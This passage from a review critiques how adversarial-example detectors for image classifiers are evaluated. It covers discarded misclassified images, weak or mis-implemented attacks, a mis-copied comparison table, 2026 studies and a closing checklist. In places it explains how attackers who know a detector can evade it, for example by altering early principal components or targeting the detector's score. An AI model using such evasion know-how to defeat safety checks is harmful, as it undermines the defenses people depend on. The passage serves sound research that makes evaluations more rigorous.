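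Cohen and colleagues discarded misclassified images before testing NNIF. This makes sense when choosing images to attack, since an attacker has no reason to change a label that is already wrong. It is harder to justify for the benign images, because a deployed detector also receives ambiguous inputs, and leaving them out probably makes false positives look rarer. Cohen and colleagues plotted the NNIF distances for misclassified images separately but left those images out of the AUCs.

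Wan and Yang count an attack only if the classifier was right before it and wrong after it, but they calculate the false positive rate over all benign test images, including any the classifier gets wrong.

Failed attacks can also distort a score. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, run each image through one classifier and a compressed copy of the image through a near-identical classifier. They flag the image if the two networks disagree about how closely it matches the known classes. Their detection rate is the share of all 10,000 attacked images that the detector flags, whether or not the attack worked.

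The paper's CIFAR-10 classifier still classified 62.7% of the images correctly under FGSM. Its accuracy without an attack was either 85.6% or 91.4% (the paper gives both figures), so the attack succeeded on only about a quarter of the images. The reported FGSM detection rate is 100%, so the detector caught every successful attack. A lower rate would be ambiguous. At 95%, for example, the detector could have caught anywhere from about 80% to 100% of the successful attacks.

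Discarding failed attacks can leave a different set of images for each attack. In the NNIF experiments, DeepFool changed the label of 96% of CIFAR-10 test images, while EAD changed only 48%. Cohen and colleagues seem to have kept only the successful attacks, judging by how they explain their SVHN results. If so, the EAD score comes from the half of the images that were easiest to attack.

The definition of an attack varies too. *Provable Adversarial Detection* includes Gaussian blur among its 13 attacks, although blurring an image doesn't involve searching for a change that fools the classifier.

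Weak attacks also make detectors look better. On MNIST, Feinman and colleagues' dropout score detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with a false positive rate below 1%, but only 75% of CW images when Carlini and Wagner tested it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that public libraries often reimplement attacks without checking them against the originals, which can weaken the attacks or introduce subtle bugs.

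### The blank border of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel's principal-component detector worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10 because it relied on the blank border around MNIST digits, where pixels in benign images are nearly always zero. If an attack raises a border pixel by even one 8-bit step, the new value is highly abnormal, so a peculiarity of MNIST looked like a general property of adversarial examples.

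Carlini and Wagner traced the result to the border. They also found that an attacker could evade the detector on MNIST by changing only the earlier components, which leaves the border nearly blank.

Detectors that use a neural network trained to recognise adversarial images also did much worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner tested two of these detectors, and both caught about 98% of CW images on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they wrongly flagged 40% of benign images when catching 70% of CW images.

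### A comparison table that doesn't match its source

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas compare their detector with NNIF in a table of results from earlier papers. The table below lists their CIFAR-10 figures for NNIF alongside those in the original NNIF paper. The last column gives their own detector's detection rates.

| Attack | NNIF as quoted | NNIF trained on FGSM, embedding only | NNIF trained on the tested attack, all layers | New method's detection rate |
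|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.75 | 87.75 | 99.96 | 100.00 |
| JSMA | 98.95 | 94.81 | 99.50 | 98.60 |
| DeepFool | 97.98 | 97.98 | 99.32 | 100.00 |
| CW | 98.98 | 98.98 | 99.50 | 97.80 |
| PGD | 99.34 | 93.94 | 98.31 | 100.00 |
| EAD | 86.95 | 86.95 | 95.09 | 98.90 |

Four of the six quoted figures, and all six CIFAR-100 figures, come from the test in which Cohen and colleagues trained NNIF only on FGSM and used only the embedding. The JSMA figure of 98.95 is the score for Mahalanobis distance, one row above NNIF in the original table. The PGD figure of 99.34 does not appear in the NNIF paper's results and is probably 93.94 with two digits swapped.

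Both errors make NNIF look better than it did in that test, but the choice of test usually makes it look worse. On CIFAR-100, for example, the table lists 81.87 for NNIF against PGD, while its AUC was 96.60 when it used all layers and trained on PGD.

NNIF's FGSM-trained results seem a fair comparison, because the new method doesn't train on any attack and these results test NNIF on attacks it hasn't seen. But the table doesn't label them as results on unseen attacks, so a reader could easily mistake them for NNIF's best results.

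The table also compares detection rates with AUCs, which works against the new method because a detector that catches 98% of attacks with no false alarms has an AUC of at least 98%. However, Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas chose the threshold so that every clean image would pass, so the absence of false alarms isn't an independent result.

Even a correctly copied table would be weak evidence because the two papers used different networks. The two papers whose AUCs for LID against CW differed by 17 points also used different networks.

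### How researchers tested detectors in 2026

Recent papers often apply strict tests for either false alarms or attackers who know about the detector, but seldom for both. The table compares four papers from October and November 2026. STL-10 is a dataset of photographs in ten classes, with larger images than those in CIFAR-10.

| Study | What the attacker knew | Datasets | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
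| Wan and Yang | Classifier only | ImageNet and three others | True positive rate at 0.1% or 0.5% target false positives |
| *Learning to Verify* | Classifier and detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | AUC; true positive rate at 1% and 5% false positives |
| *GraphRectify* | Classifier and detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | AUC; accuracy at one threshold |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Tested both ways | CIFAR-10, STL-10, Tiny ImageNet | Mostly AUC |

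Wan and Yang have by far the best measurement of false positives. But they trained their detector on PGD images with a perturbation budget of 3/255, and all five test attacks used that same budget. None was designed to evade the detector, so the 99.97% score doesn't measure how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

*Learning to Verify* has the strongest test against informed attackers. Its detector is a second network that measures how much support there is for the classifier's prediction. The study attacks each detector's own score and counts only attacks that change the label to a chosen class and stay within the permitted size. At a 1% false positive rate, the new detector caught 21.5% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. A simplified Mahalanobis detector caught between 0% and 3% of attacks on the three datasets.

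The study's results against its CW-style attack may depend more on the size of the perturbation than on the norm. That attack had an L2 limit of 3.0, while the others could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of only 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, so the CW-style attack could make much larger perturbations on those datasets. On a full-size STL-10 image of 96 by 96 pixels, the same change has an L2 length of 5.2, so the CW-style attack was the more tightly limited one. If the study used full-size images, this could explain why the detector caught 62% of CW-style attacks on STL-10 at a 5% false positive rate, but under 3% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

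The study also tested the detector without the "signatures" in its title, which are patterns of activations that help generate difficult training examples. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 83.2% without them and 79.1% with them. The signatures mainly helped the second network label clean images correctly.

*GraphRectify* covers more conditions, with 2,700 results from three datasets, three pairs of networks, five amounts of training data, five versions of the detector, four attacks and three random seeds. Its AUC averages 87.7% but ranges from 56.4% on STL-10 with the least training data to 95.4% on SVHN with the most. Its average accuracy is 70.8%. If half the test inputs were adversarial, this could mean catching 52% of attacks while wrongly flagging 10% of clean inputs, or catching 92% while wrongly flagging 50%.

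The paper's informed attacks may also be weaker than they seem. The detector's AUC was 83.6% against one-step FGSM and 91.2% against a 100-step attack, though more steps should make evasion easier. The attacks give equal, fixed weight to the classifier's loss and the term for evading the detector, so the extra steps may have gone into making the classifier more confident in an already wrong label.

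A detector's score is also worth comparing with that of a simple baseline. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their detector with one that uses only the classifier's highest softmax probability. With one of the CLIP models on Tiny ImageNet, the baseline had a higher AUC than their detector against four of the five attacks, including PGD (99.4% versus 98.2%).

### A checklist for a new claim

1. Did the attacker know about the detector, and did the attack target the score that the detector actually uses?
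2. Did more attack steps make evasion easier? If not, the attack may be badly designed.
3. What is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or lower, and how many benign inputs support that figure?
4. At a realistic share of attacks, how many alarms would be false?
5. Did the researchers keep misclassified images in the benign set and count only successful attacks?
6. Did the detector train on the same attack, at the same size, that it faced in the test?
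7. Does it work on more than MNIST, and does it beat a simple score on the same images?
8. Do the figures for competing detectors match the original papers, and do they come from comparable tests?
9. If the claim covers all perturbations up to some size, would Tramèr's theorem imply a classifier more robust than any known?
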